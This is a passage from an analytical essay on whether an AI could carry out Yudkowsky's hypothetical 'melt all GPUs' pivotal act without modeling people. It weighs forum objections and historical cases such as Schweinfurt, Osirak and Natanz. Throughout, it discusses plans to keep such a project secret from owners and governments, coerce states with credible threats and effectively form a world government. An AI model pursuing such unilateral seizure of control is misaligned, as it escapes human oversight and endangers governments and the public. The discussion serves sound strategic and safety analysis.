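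Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off that designs drugs, continues this line of work. In February 2026 the company announced that its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how well such systems handle unfamiliar molecules. According to Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, the engine scored about 76% on a test of how antibodies bind to their targets, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3. However, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, nobody had independently replicated the company's results, and no human had yet received any of its molecules.

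Developers increasingly use more general AI systems to direct narrow ones. Isomorphic Labs' funding announcement (2026) describes combining its prediction models with agents that reason about complex biological systems. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is a language model tuned for biology, and The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* describes a plugin that connects it to more than 50 databases and tools, including AlphaFold. Financial Express' *What is OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind and how it differs from Google DeepMind AlphaFold* contrasts AlphaFold, which predicts what a molecule looks like and how it binds, with GPT-Rosalind, which proposes hypotheses and plans experiments. In Yudkowsky's terms, the language model or the scientists using it do the deeper steps.

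The most striking results of 2026 are in mathematics. In September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents in parallel and cost millions of dollars. In October the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 more manuscripts. Nearly every one came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

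Ngo was right that AI would make rapid progress in mathematics, but that progress has come from general models trained on enormous amounts of human writing, not from a program that learned mathematics the way AlphaZero learned Go. It is hard to tell from outside whether these models think shallowly or deeply. Ten thousand agents working at once could be producing a huge number of shallow thoughts, which is the surprise Yudkowsky imagined, or a huge number of deep ones.

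The program Lean can check a mathematical proof even if nobody understands it, but no such program can certify that a new kind of machine will work in the open world. This matters because mathematicians can believe a proof without learning much from it, as they told NPR about the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

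General models are improving at chemistry too. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces a test of 99 medicinal chemistry problems. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol earned 58.2%. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 83.3%, was worse at choosing compounds and predicting their numerical properties than at explaining evidence.

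Narrower models can still outperform general ones on some tasks. Arab News' *Smaller AI models challenge ‘bigger is better’ thinking in longevity research* reports that specialized models from Insilico Medicine, a drug discovery company, matched or beat most leading general models on biological data about ageing. Insilico designed both the models and the test, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. The specialized models are also language models, so they may still have learned a lot from human writing despite their small size and narrow subject.

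AI can do some advanced science, much more than it could when Garrabrant made his claim, but we don't yet know whether it can do so in every field without modeling people. AlphaFold succeeded on a well-defined question with plenty of experimental data, and people chose the question and decided what to do with the answers. The nanotechnology Yudkowsky imagines has no comparable data.

Laboratories have had little commercial reason to try building human-blind AI, so the success of general models doesn't prove that it can't work. Shah expected laboratories to take the easier route of learning from people, and they did. To build a human-blind AI today, a developer would have to give up the training data behind the strongest general results or remove what a model had learned about people, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

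## The case that the result depends on how people react

Shah raised the main objection in a 2019 comment on *Thoughts on Human Models*, two years before his conversation with Garrabrant. He asked in what circumstances it would help to have AI that does not model people.

Shah first argued that avoiding human models makes an AI less useful. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want rules out half of them, so picking one behaviour out of a million takes about 20 bits. He expected the most useful AIs to be those that gather the most of this information and interpret it correctly, and such AIs would understand people very well.

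Shah thought developers could do without human models in two situations: very strong global coordination, or a sudden leap by a single developer whose AI would soon be able to carry out a pivotal act. In the second case, the developer could take its time over safety after the act, so research on avoiding human models would matter mainly before then. But the AI would have to help its makers take over the world without considering "how human society will respond to any action it takes". To Shah, this seemed to leave only plans that humans come up with. He thought this would be particularly difficult to accomplish, but said he had no strong argument besides intuition and that every other path might look even worse.

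Others have since supplied some of the missing argument, mostly in forum comments that treat Yudkowsky's example as a thought experiment. Their objections cover all four parts of the strategic layer, and answering some of them would take much more knowledge of people than answering others.

### Keeping the project secret

Yudkowsky doubts that the owners of any big AI laboratory, or the governments they answer to, would knowingly go along with a pivotal act. If he is right, they would stop a project they discovered early, so it would have to stay secret until they could no longer stop it.

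An engineer's answer is to tell very few people about the project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows has a 2% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that n people keep the secret for t years is 0.98^(nt), which is about 5% for fifty people over three years and about 55% for ten. An AI that did the work of the other forty would therefore make the project about eleven times as likely to stay secret. This would require no knowledge of how people behave.

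The 2%, however, depends on how people behave. If it were 10%, even the group of ten would have only a 4% chance. Somebody has to choose the ten and predict what each will do on learning what the machines are for, though the prediction can be rough and covers only a few people whom the operators already know. If the ten have to lie to their employer for three years, they also need to predict what the employer will believe.

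Owners who hide their chips are an easier problem. Yudkowsky imagines machines that search the whole surface of the Earth, so their designer needs to know how people could hide a chip but not who will try.

### Substitutes, redesigned chips and new factories

One commenter said that CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer, can do much of the work GPUs do. The commenter recalled a paper in which a group of CPUs roughly matched the GPUs of the time, but thought it might be biased because everyone who wrote it worked for Intel, which makes CPUs. Another commenter said that today's CPUs can run models that were state of the art less than ten years ago with little loss of accuracy. If that trend continues, a world without GPUs would be only a few years behind a world with them.

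A third commenter replied that running an old model is much easier than training a new one, and that GPUs are about 20 times better than CPUs at training. The commenter used a published estimate that the computation needed for a given result halves every 16 months. At that rate, better methods would make up for the difference in about six years. The commenter expected it to take decades, because researchers had achieved that rate with GPUs. They improve their methods largely by trial and error, and slower chips would allow far fewer trials.

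Some evidence suggests that better methods also help less when models are trained with little computing power. Researchers at MIT FutureTech compared an older kind of language model with the transformer, the design behind today's models. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. People without much computing power would gain less from the next such idea, and might not notice its value.

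An AI that knows what people could do with CPUs could answer most of the engineering and economic questions about substituting them for GPUs, but it could not work out how much people would be willing to spend. Using CPUs would cost 20 times as much, and a government that had just lost all its GPUs might decide to pay that, at least until CPUs ran short.

The commenter who raised CPUs also objected that the chip industry would be able to study the machines and might learn which features they use to tell a forbidden chip from a permitted one. It could then design an AI chip that the machines leave alone. To withstand this, a ban might have to cover many more existing chips.

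Each additional kind of chip that the machines destroy slows AI further but does more damage to the economy, which gives more governments a reason to fight the ban. At the extremes, according to the same discussion, destroying no computers does not slow AI at all, while destroying every computer stops it indefinitely but also destroys the world's supply chains. The machines' designer can make them harder to evade without predicting how anyone will react. But deciding how many kinds of chip to destroy means weighing how well chip designers could work around the ban against how angry it would make everyone else who needs a computer.

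Rebuilding is the simplest countermeasure, and wartime governments have often repaired bombed factories. One commenter thought the possibility of rebuilding left the plan with no good option. If the machines destroy the GPUs once and stop, people will build more while those responsible are in prison. If an AI stays on to enforce the ban and runs on GPUs, then GPUs still exist. If it can run without them, destroying them did not prevent anyone from building such an AI.

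The ban could avoid this problem by exempting the enforcer's own GPUs, or the machines could carry on without a powerful AI to direct them. But an exemption would leave the only remaining AI chips with the people who had destroyed everyone else's, and governments would have a strong reason to seize them.

Another reply in the discussion was that the plan might well need more moves later, but that anyone who had got this far would be able to make them. This reply has some merit because responding to people takes less knowledge than predicting them. Machines could destroy each new factory as it appeared without a prediction of who would build it, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without a weather forecast. This works as long as the machines act faster than people do and no human response does permanent damage before the machines can counter it. The argument probably holds for new factories,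 which take years to build, but it doesn't hold for a raid on the laboratory.

### Arrest and seizure

One commenter asked Yudkowsky whether he expected one or more major governments to back the team that melted the GPUs. Without such backing, the commenter expected the nearest authority to immediately arrest the team, confiscate its AI, and force the team to use it for other goals. That could be worse than ordinary failure, since a government would control an extremely powerful AI while its rivals had lost their chips.

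Yudkowsky partly answers this in how he defines the act. The intervention he says would save the world for an extended period includes the reactions of existing political entities and of interest groups that would try to shut the team down and build new chip factories. Someone defending his view said that if Iceland did it, Iceland would have to avoid having its AI project bombed in response and remain able to destroy new GPUs until humanity had worked out what to do next. If another country bombed the servers or kidnapped the researchers, the attempt would have failed.

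This makes the example consistent by adding political survival to the requirements, but it does not explain how Iceland would meet them. The critic in that exchange had thought melting the GPUs was a single act, but it now seemed much more involved, requiring the AI to escalate a conflict with every major military power and still win. The critic could not see how an AI could do that without modeling humans, since a government might send a special forces team or missiles.

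The defender answered that a team far away, on the Moon, on Mars or deep in the Earth's crust, could do without an AI's help in modeling people for a very long time. So could a team that had used its AI to build fast-running computer copies of human minds. The AI would only have to think about physics within a small volume of space, output a few complicated machines, and ignore the rest of the world. The defender thought this could be astoundingly difficult and still be far easier than aligning an AI with human values in general.

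The critic partly agreed, though the plan now seemed much crazier than "melt the GPUs" had suggested. Distance reduces how much the team has to know about people, because a team that nobody can reach doesn't need to predict who will come after it. But the team has to reach the Moon before it melts anything. Until then it depends on people who could stop it, and a launch to the Moon is hard to keep secret. Copies of human minds don't remove human models from the plan either, because the copies would be people, or close to it, and would do the predicting themselves.

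The critic also suggested a compromise: giving the AI a very restricted picture of humans, for instance as soldiers with guns. The AI could then defend a building without knowing why anyone would attack it. This picture is close to knowing what people could do, and is about the least that would meet the objection if the team stayed on Earth. It would help against a raid, but not against a court order or an employee who changed sides.

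The critic also expected researchers everywhere, perhaps including members of the team itself, to come to regard AI alignment as megalomania. A small group would then have to solve the problem alone, and would probably fail. This did not much trouble the defender, who thought that once the immediate danger was over, humanity could take twenty or a hundred years to argue about whether the act had been proper. That is reasonable if the ban holds for a hundred years, but if it holds for ten, people have to solve alignment in that time, and the number willing to work on it depends on what they think of those who imposed the ban. Better machines would not change their minds, so this part of the objection requires at least a crude forecast of opinion.

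### Making a credible threat

Yudkowsky replied directly to the question about arrest, saying that the machines could do more than melt GPUs. If an AI could get them to do that safely, he wrote, it would probably not be much harder to have them melt other things, "or demonstrate the credibly threatening ability to do so".

If the machines melt the weapons that a government sends against the team, rather than the team only threatening to melt things, the team is safe whatever the government believes or wants. Strategists call this denial, and it fits the engineering-only view. But it makes the plan much bigger, because the team would have to be able to disarm any state that attacked it. Another commenter concluded that a pivotal act worthy of the name would essentially turn the AI team into a world government.

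A threat is cheaper because the team may never have to carry it out, but it works only through the decision of the government that receives it. In a simple model, the government gives in if

C < q × H

where C is what it would lose by giving in, H is what it would lose if the team carried out the threat, and q is the probability it assigns to the team doing so. Say that H is 100 and q is one half. The government gives in if surrender costs it less than 50. A demonstration can raise q, and more powerful machines can raise H, so engineering certainly helps. But C, H and q are all what the government takes them to be. A government that expects further demands after the first, or that would fall from power if it gave in, may put C at 90 and fight.

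Yudkowsky offered the threat in answer to a worry about how people would react, but whether the threat works also depends on how people react. The team therefore has to predict how the threatened government will see its own situation, just as the leader in a Stackelberg game has to predict the follower's response.

How damaging this is depends on how accurate the prediction has to be. A defender could say that we hardly need a deep theory of human nature to expect a government to prefer keeping its air force to losing it. If H is enormous and the demonstration leaves no doubt, nearly any plausible value of C is low enough. The person who used the example of Iceland thought it plausible that the entire world would give way for ten years or so after such an overwhelming display of force, and mentioned similar cases in which world powers had been surprisingly passive. But this is a forecast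 about nearly two hundred governments, several of them with nuclear weapons, and one exception may be enough to start a war. The same person would have felt much better about a plan that did not need this forecast.

The same problem comes up if the team finds a protector. Yudkowsky mentioned Singapore as a possible partner. The commenter who had asked about arrest doubted that a small government would be enough, because several major governments would be very tempted to take the AI and the team from it, and because Singapore would face tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure after helping to destroy so much of other people's property. The reply was that Singapore would be a less attractive target if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. This reply also depends on a prediction about how other governments would judge the risk.

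### When rivals know the plan

The team would have to keep the project secret for it to survive its early stages, then reveal it at the right moment, because a threat works only if people know about it. People might guess the team's intentions before then.

One reader worried that Yudkowsky's repeated talk of burning all GPUs encourages a race, because a developer that does not build AGI first can expect someone else to burn its GPUs. The reader added that such talk makes people who work on AI safety look like supervillains. Another forum commenter claimed that credible plans for a pivotal act may drive a race, and modeled this as a game between two equally capable players.

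A simple game of this kind, with invented payoffs, shows how it could happen. Two developers each choose whether to be careful or to rush. If the rival is careful, a developer gets 10 from being careful and 8 from rushing, because rushing is dangerous. If the rival rushes, a developer gets 7 from being careful and 4 from rushing, provided that coming second means only losing some customers. With these payoffs, a developer should be careful whatever the rival does.

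Now suppose that whoever comes first will melt the other's chips, so being careful while the rival rushes is worth 1 instead of 7. Let r be the probability that the rival rushes. Being careful is worth 10(1 − r) + r = 10 − 9r on average, and rushing is worth 8(1 − r) + 4r = 8 − 4r. Both developers would still prefer that both were careful, but each will rush if it thinks r is above 0.4. A government that could destroy the project before its machines were ready would face a similar choice, with a first strike in place of rushing.

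Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, argued that a norm in favour of pivotal acts need not speed up a race. He meant a norm for good people who happen to have an AI capable of such an act. He reasoned that bad people would act regardless of the norm, while good people should be equally happy for any other good person to go first and so would have no reason to race one another. Alexander granted that "good" and "bad" were very simplistic, but did not think more moral complexity would change the calculation much.

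The game above changes considerably if the developers can't tell which kind of person they face. The outcome depends on r, and r depends on what each developer believes about the other. Two well-meaning laboratories that distrust each other could both put r above 0.4, and so could two governments that are each certain of their own good intentions. Alexander's argument depends on good people recognizing one another, which may be the hardest part in a race between companies or between the United States and China.

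A team that wanted to avoid provoking its rivals would have to estimate r as the rivals see it, which means predicting what they believe about the team's intentions. A list of possible responses would not provide that prediction. Keeping the plan secret would help while the secrecy lasted, but rivals could suspect a capable laboratory of having such a plan even if it had none.

### Suppliers, sites and consent

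Even if the machines copy themselves, the team first has to build some in a laboratory. The laboratory depends on a landlord and an electricity supplier, and the AI that designed the machines probably belongs to a company with shareholders.

Most of the people involved would not be opponents, so the operators can ask a supplier whether it will deliver instead of having to predict it. Ordinary businesses work this way without a superhuman model of anybody. But the operators can't ask people to consent to the plan without revealing it, so they have to guess how each person would answer when deciding whom to tell and what to leave out. Experienced managers could probably guess well enough for a handful of suppliers. The owners of the company and the government of the country are harder, because either could end the project by refusing.

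Yudkowsky concedes this point. He wrote that even if somebody solved the alignment problem, he did not see how anyone would get into a position to melt the GPUs "in a realistic way, in anything like the current world". The exceptions he could imagine were that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would form a team cut off from the rest of the company or suddenly make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He expected owners and governments to see nothing wrong with making an AI more and more powerful until it destroyed the world by accident, but to refuse any deliberate pivotal act. His concession therefore also covers the pivotal act that he does not name.

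He still considers this problem much easier than alignment, though that is little reassurance because he thinks alignment is close to impossible. He called it a "sociological problem" that looks a lot less impossible, but said he does not know how to solve it. He found it much easier to imagine the pact with Singapore than to see how anyone would safely align the AI.

The commenter who had asked about arrest had not realized that Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act had a significant political component, and suggested that he mention it more often. Otherwise, the commenter feared, somebody might miraculously solve alignment, only for the plan to fail because nobody had been working on the political problem. Governments acting together could give the consent that a secret project lacks, but negotiating it with one another would also require an understanding of people.

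## What happened when states destroyed or withheld an opponent's equipment

Most arguments about how people would respond to losing their chips are thought experiments. But governments have often destroyed or withheld equipment that an opponent needed, and historians know a good deal about how the opponents responded. In some cases historians also know what the planners expected, so they can check whether the planners overlooked a response or considered it but misjudged it.

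### German ball bearings in 1943

During the Second World War, American air planners looked for a product that German industry could not do without. Ball bearings seemed ideal because most fast-moving machinery needs them and plants around one town, Schweinfurt, made about half of Germany's. The Combined Chiefs of Staff's *Plan for Combined Bomber Offensive from the United Kingdom* (1943) estimated that destroying the chosen plants would eliminate 76% of production, with "immediate and critical repercussions" for tanks, aircraft and artillery.

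The plan drew on the work of the Committee of Operations Analysts, a group of officers, officials and civilian experts. *The CBO Plan*, a chapter of the official American history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, reports that for each industry the committee asked the minimum output Germany needed, what stockpiles and substitutes it had, and how long a loss would take to affect the front. The committee knew that the Germans might use standby factories, cut inessential consumption or draw on stores.

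Their list of possible responses was therefore quite good. But British and American economic authorities believed that stockpiling bearings was impractical and that Germany had not done it. The committee expected the effects of an attack to begin within about a month.

American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943, and production there in September was 35% of its earlier level. After they attacked again on 14 October, an American general announced that the entire works was inactive and that the Germans might eventually restore it to 25% of capacity, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Works Inactive* (1943). However, the Americans had lost 62 of their 228 bombers in the second attack, and they did not return for four months.

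After the war, the US Strategic Bombing Survey examined the industry's records and questioned German officials. Its summary report, which appears in Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), describes how the Germans used those months. They gave one official unlimited priority for men and materials, began to spread production over more sites, redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and drew on substantial stocks. The bombs had also damaged the machine tools much less than the buildings, which helped the Germans recover. Despite further attacks, production was back to its earlier level by autumn 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks measurably affected essential war production.

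The economist Mancur Olson later criticized the kind of model that makes such a plan look promising, as a column on VoxEU recounts. These models assume that production needs each input in a fixed proportion. If a tank takes b bearings and s tonnes of steel, a country with B bearings and S tonnes of steel can build at most

min(B/b, S/s)

tanks. When bearings are the scarce input, losing a third of them means losing a third of the tanks. Germany probably did lose about a third of its bearing production in September 1943. Half of production fell to 35% of its earlier level, and if the other half held steady, the total was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.35, or about 68%. But tank production need not fall if designers can reduce b, or if somebody has a warehouse full of bearings.

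A list of possible responses would have been enough to reveal the weakness of this plan. A worst-case planner would have assumed that Germany had stocks and could find substitutes, and so would not have counted on quick results. The committee had considered stocks but in effect dismissed them because of what it believed German managers had done. However, the committee could not have used the list to choose a different target, because the Germans could adapt to some extent to the loss of almost anything. Choosing between targets required an estimate of how well they would adapt to each loss.

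### Attacking again after every repair

The attacks on German synthetic fuel plants, which began in May 1944, were far more successful. Output fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September. The Germans put as many as 350,000 men to work on repairs, dispersal and underground construction, and they quickly got the plants partly running again. But this time the bombers came back. According to the Survey, the workers who did the rebuilding had a saying: "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again." At Leuna, the largest plant, several thousand workers restored some production about ten days after the first attack. The Allies attacked it 22 times in all, and its production from the first attack until the end of the war averaged 9% of capacity.

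This supports the argument that responding to people takes less knowledge than predicting them. The Allies had to notice when a plant was running again and be able to attack it before it had produced much, but they did not need to know how the Germans would organize the repairs. It also helped that the plants were too large and complex for the Germans to break up and move easily. An AI with no model of people could work out that kind of fact.

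Continuing the attacks took a large effort, however. The Allies flew 6,552 bomber sorties against Leuna alone, and they could do so only because they had already defeated most of the German air force.

The analysts had also misjudged fuel. They ranked it below bearings, partly because they thought spare refineries would cushion the loss. They also failed to appreciate that the synthetic fuel plants made much of the nitrogen Germany needed for explosives, so the attacks caused a German ammunition shortage that nobody had planned.

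A planner who intends to react to countermeasures must also be able to see them. In the second half of 1943, Allied intelligence estimated that Germany was building 645 single-engine fighters a month. German records later showed that it was building 851, about a third more. *The Autumn Crisis*, another chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, says the analysts naturally tended to overstate the damage and underestimate the recovery.

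The raids also led the Germans to disperse their aircraft factories. Moving them probably delayed production more than the bombs did, but it left the industry better able to withstand later attacks. Germany accepted 39,807 new aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before any attack on the plants. Much of the increase came from plans to expand fighter production, which the Germans had adopted because the bombing alarmed them.

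Machines that search the Earth's whole surface would presumably detect more than the Allies did, but their opponents would still learn from each attack how to make the next one harder.

### Blockades and chip export controls

An opponent who can't get new equipment still has the old equipment and can look for other suppliers. Harrison (2020) argues in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy* that we can understand the effects of economic warfare only after considering how the opponent adapts. Modern economies were surprisingly resilient during the First World War, although many influential people had thought before 1914 that they were too complex to survive a sudden interruption of supplies.

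Germany expected its submarines to starve Britain into defeat within weeks. For a time the submarines met their targets for sinking cargoes, but British farmers produced more food, and consumers ate less meat and sugar and more bread and potatoes, without any loss of nutrition. The campaign also alienated the United States, which entered the war as Britain's de facto ally.

Germany's leaders knew that attacking ships would make enemies of neutral countries, and Harrison says that is why using the submarines took nerve. They also needed to know whether Britain would give in before American help made a difference. They predicted that it would, and they were wrong. A list of possible reactions would not have prevented this mistake, because they had misjudged Britain's resolve and the timing.

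Blockades have sometimes worked much better. By 1944 the Americans had largely cut Japan off from its occupied territories, and the Strategic Bombing Survey judged that the blockade alone would have halved Japanese war production by August 1945. Yet Harrison also argues that fear of blockade had encouraged German and Japanese aggression, because both countries wanted to seize land that could supply them. A government that expected to lose its chips could likewise rush to get what it needed first.

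The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The first rules banned chips above certain performance levels, so Nvidia, the leading designer, sold Chinese customers versions just below those levels. Washington restricted those versions a year later, but Chinese companies had time to stock up on them first. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. American prosecutors have also charged people with smuggling restricted chips to China through other countries, and Huawei and other Chinese companies have developed chips of their own.

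These responses were easy to list in advance. Blockaded countries usually stockpile, smuggle and find substitutes, and one forum commenter expected people to counter Yudkowsky's machines by designing chips that fall just outside a ban. The effect of these responses is harder to predict, because it depends on how much money the Chinese government is willing to spend on its own chip industry and how many traders will risk prison. The delay is also hard to measure afterwards, because nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have advanced with all the chips they wanted.

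### An attack that started a weapons program

Some responses have little to do with repairing or replacing the equipment. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, because it feared that Iraq would use it to get nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the attack forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route to a weapon, but also led it to start a covert weapons program. That program was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was nearly able to build a nuclear weapon.

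The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money for the country's nuclear program. It suggests the program might have succeeded if he had not given other countries a reason to go to war with Iraq in 1991. Inspectors who entered Iraq after that war were surprised at how extensive the program was, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

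The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds as a military operation but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. The attack changes how hard it is for the victim to build a weapon and how much the victim wants one. Let p be the probability that the victim seriously tries to build a weapon, and s the probability that it succeeds if it tries. The attack reduces the danger only if it reduces p × s.

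Suppose, with invented numbers, that without an attack a state has a 30% chance of trying to build a weapon and a 50% chance of succeeding if it tries. The chance of a weapon is then 15%. An attack that cuts the chance of success to 20% but raises the chance of trying to 90% increases the chance of a weapon to 18%.

Israel had to forecast how Saddam would react to estimate how much the attack would raise p. A list of his possible responses would not have been enough. Iraq might have ended up with a weapon whether or not Israel attacked, so the worst outcome was much the same in both cases, and Israel could not easily use worst-case planning to choose between them.

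Historians also disagree about how much danger the reactor posed, so it is hard to say how many years the attack gained. If the reactor was a poor way of making a bomb, Israel delayed a program that was unlikely to succeed and provoked a more serious one.

Israel's other well-known strike, which destroyed a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria in 2007, seems to have gone differently. There is no public evidence that Syria ever rebuilt the reactor. Chellaney (2025) writes in the opinion article *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* that the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them, but a government can keep an ambition for decades without building anything.

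Israel did not publicly admit to the strike until 2018. Former officials have said they kept quiet so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid retaliating without being humiliated. If so, the plan included a forecast of how Assad would react to silence and to a public admission, and the forecast seems to have been right. A list of possible responses would have included retaliation, but Israel could not have used it to work out how to make retaliation less likely.

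Syria's failure to rebuild is weaker evidence than it looks, because a civil war began there in 2011. Assad might have rebuilt if the country had stayed at peace for another ten years.

### Iran's centrifuges and the loss of inspections

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is closer to a pure test of repair. The plant uses centrifuges, machines that spin uranium at high speed to concentrate the kind useful in reactors and bombs. The number installed peaked at 8,692 in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor, and within about three months Iran had taken roughly 1,000 out of service. Albright, Brannan and Walrond infer in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that these machines had broken. Centrifuges at Natanz often broke, but usually not so many at once. Outside analysts have blamed Stuxnet, a malicious program.

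Iran recovered quickly. Israel National News, relaying a Washington Post report, described a hurried and apparently successful effort to replace the broken machines, even though sanctions prevented Iran from buying nuclear equipment abroad. Production was expected to hold steady or rise slightly.

The Natanz plant still had problems. PBS (2011) reported that only about 60% of the installed centrifuges were enriching uranium, and that enrichment had stopped for a time in November 2010. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) found that average production had risen to about 150 kg of low-enriched uranium a month, but that Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to achieve it.

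These figures suggest a modest delay, though production might have grown faster without the damage. Of these cases, Natanz is the one where a list would have come closest to being enough. Replacing broken machines is the obvious response, and how quickly Iran could do it depended largely on its spare parts and its ability to make more. An AI with that information could have made a reasonable estimate without knowing anything about Iranian politics.

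The attacks of June 2025 were much larger. In a twelve-day campaign, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, said the strikes had "considerably" delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons, but he did not say by how long. He added, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*, that a country with enough knowledge and technical ability can rebuild.

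Iran's main response was to restrict what outsiders could see. An IAEA report reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) says that the agency withdrew its inspectors for safety at the end of June 2025, that Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July, and that the two sides agreed in September on procedures for resuming inspections. European governments nevertheless had UN sanctions reimposed, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* (2025) describes, and in November Iran declared the agreement void.

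A second war began on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first ended, and nuclear sites were attacked again. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. By November the IAEA still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Iran said talks on restarting inspections could not resume while the American president was publicly threatening further attacks.

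The IAEA has been unable to verify about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for a weapon. If enriched further, it would in theory be enough for about ten bombs. The agency also does not know the location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing started.

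The attackers destroyed a lot of equipment but lost much of their knowledge of what remained. Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026), and by November 2026 they had access only to the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. This does not prove that Iran is building a weapon, and Grossi said in June 2026 that the widespread impression was that the stockpile had not moved.

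A planner could easily have listed the suspension of inspections as a possible response, but deciding whether the attack was worthwhile required forecasting how long the suspension would last and what Iran would do in the meantime. The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that attacks can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. It adds that an attack may halt a program for a time, but a targeted state with advanced nuclear capabilities may then increase the risk of proliferation.

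A team trying to melt the world's GPUs would have a similar problem if it relied on companies and governments for information about their chips. Much of that information now comes from sales records, electricity contracts and public announcements, which owners can stop providing. The team would need machines that could find chips without anyone's cooperation.

### What the cases can tell us about the GPU plan

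These cases show that responses can defeat a plan to destroy or withhold an opponent's equipment, even when the planners had thought carefully about responses. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because they weren't chosen at random. The raids on Schweinfurt are famous partly because they disappointed their planners, and a plan that worked may leave historians much less to study. Fuhrmann also points out in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, so there are few cases to compare.

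Most of the victims were also states at war or in a long conflict with the attacker. Many GPU owners are private companies, which might accept their losses, claim on their insurance and move into another business. But the GPU plan would hit nearly every major power at once, including those otherwise friendly to the team. Germany's submarine campaign turned neutrals into enemies in this way, on a smaller scale.

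Chip factories are probably more like the synthetic fuel plants than the bearing works, since they are enormous, intricate and hard to split up. If so, rebuilding them would take much longer than restoring production at Schweinfurt, and a team that could keep returning might hold production down for years. This somewhat favours the view that disabling computing hardware could be mostly an engineering problem.

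The biggest difference is that all the historical actions were partial. The Allies left German machine tools intact, the blockades had gaps, and Iran kept its scientists and possibly its uranium. Yudkowsky's machines would reach every GPU on Earth and remain to destroy new ones. If somebody could build them, stockpiling and smuggling would not help, because the machines would melt those GPUs too. The cases are evidence about attackers with ordinary capabilities, and they cannot refute claims about a hypothetical technology that reaches everything.

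Yet some responses did not depend on equipment the attacker had missed. The United States entered the First World War because of Germany's actions, and sinking more British ships would not have kept it out. Israel destroyed its target, an Iraqi reactor, in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by starting a secret weapons program. If machines melted every GPU, there would still be people who know how to make GPUs and governments with armies, and those governments could try to arrest the team behind the machines.

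## The case for letting human operators supply the strategy

Somebody has to plan for the governments, owners and engineers who would remain after the chips melted, but it does not have to be the AI. The natural compromise is for people to do the planning and the AI to do only the engineering. Shah allowed for this arrangement, without much enthusiasm, in his 2019 comment, writing that human plans could draw on narrow "superpowers", such as a powerful new technology.

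Governments already use engineers in roughly this way. A physicist who designs a bomb doesn't have to predict how an enemy cabinet will react to it, because that is the job of generals and ministers. They often misjudge the enemy's response, as the planners of the Schweinfurt raids did, but few people conclude that physicists should make those predictions instead.

A forum post titled *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces a set of safety principles from Yudkowsky's fiction, and one of them, "operator-looping", is close to this compromise. Under this principle, operators should do any vital or dangerous part of the AI's thinking that they can understand and do themselves, as long as they don't slow the AI down so much that it becomes useless. Operators can understand strategy better than most kinds of thinking, since people have always done it. They are also fast enough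 when the other side needs years to build a new factory, but perhaps not when soldiers are on their way to the laboratory.

### Designing a transit system without mentioning passengers

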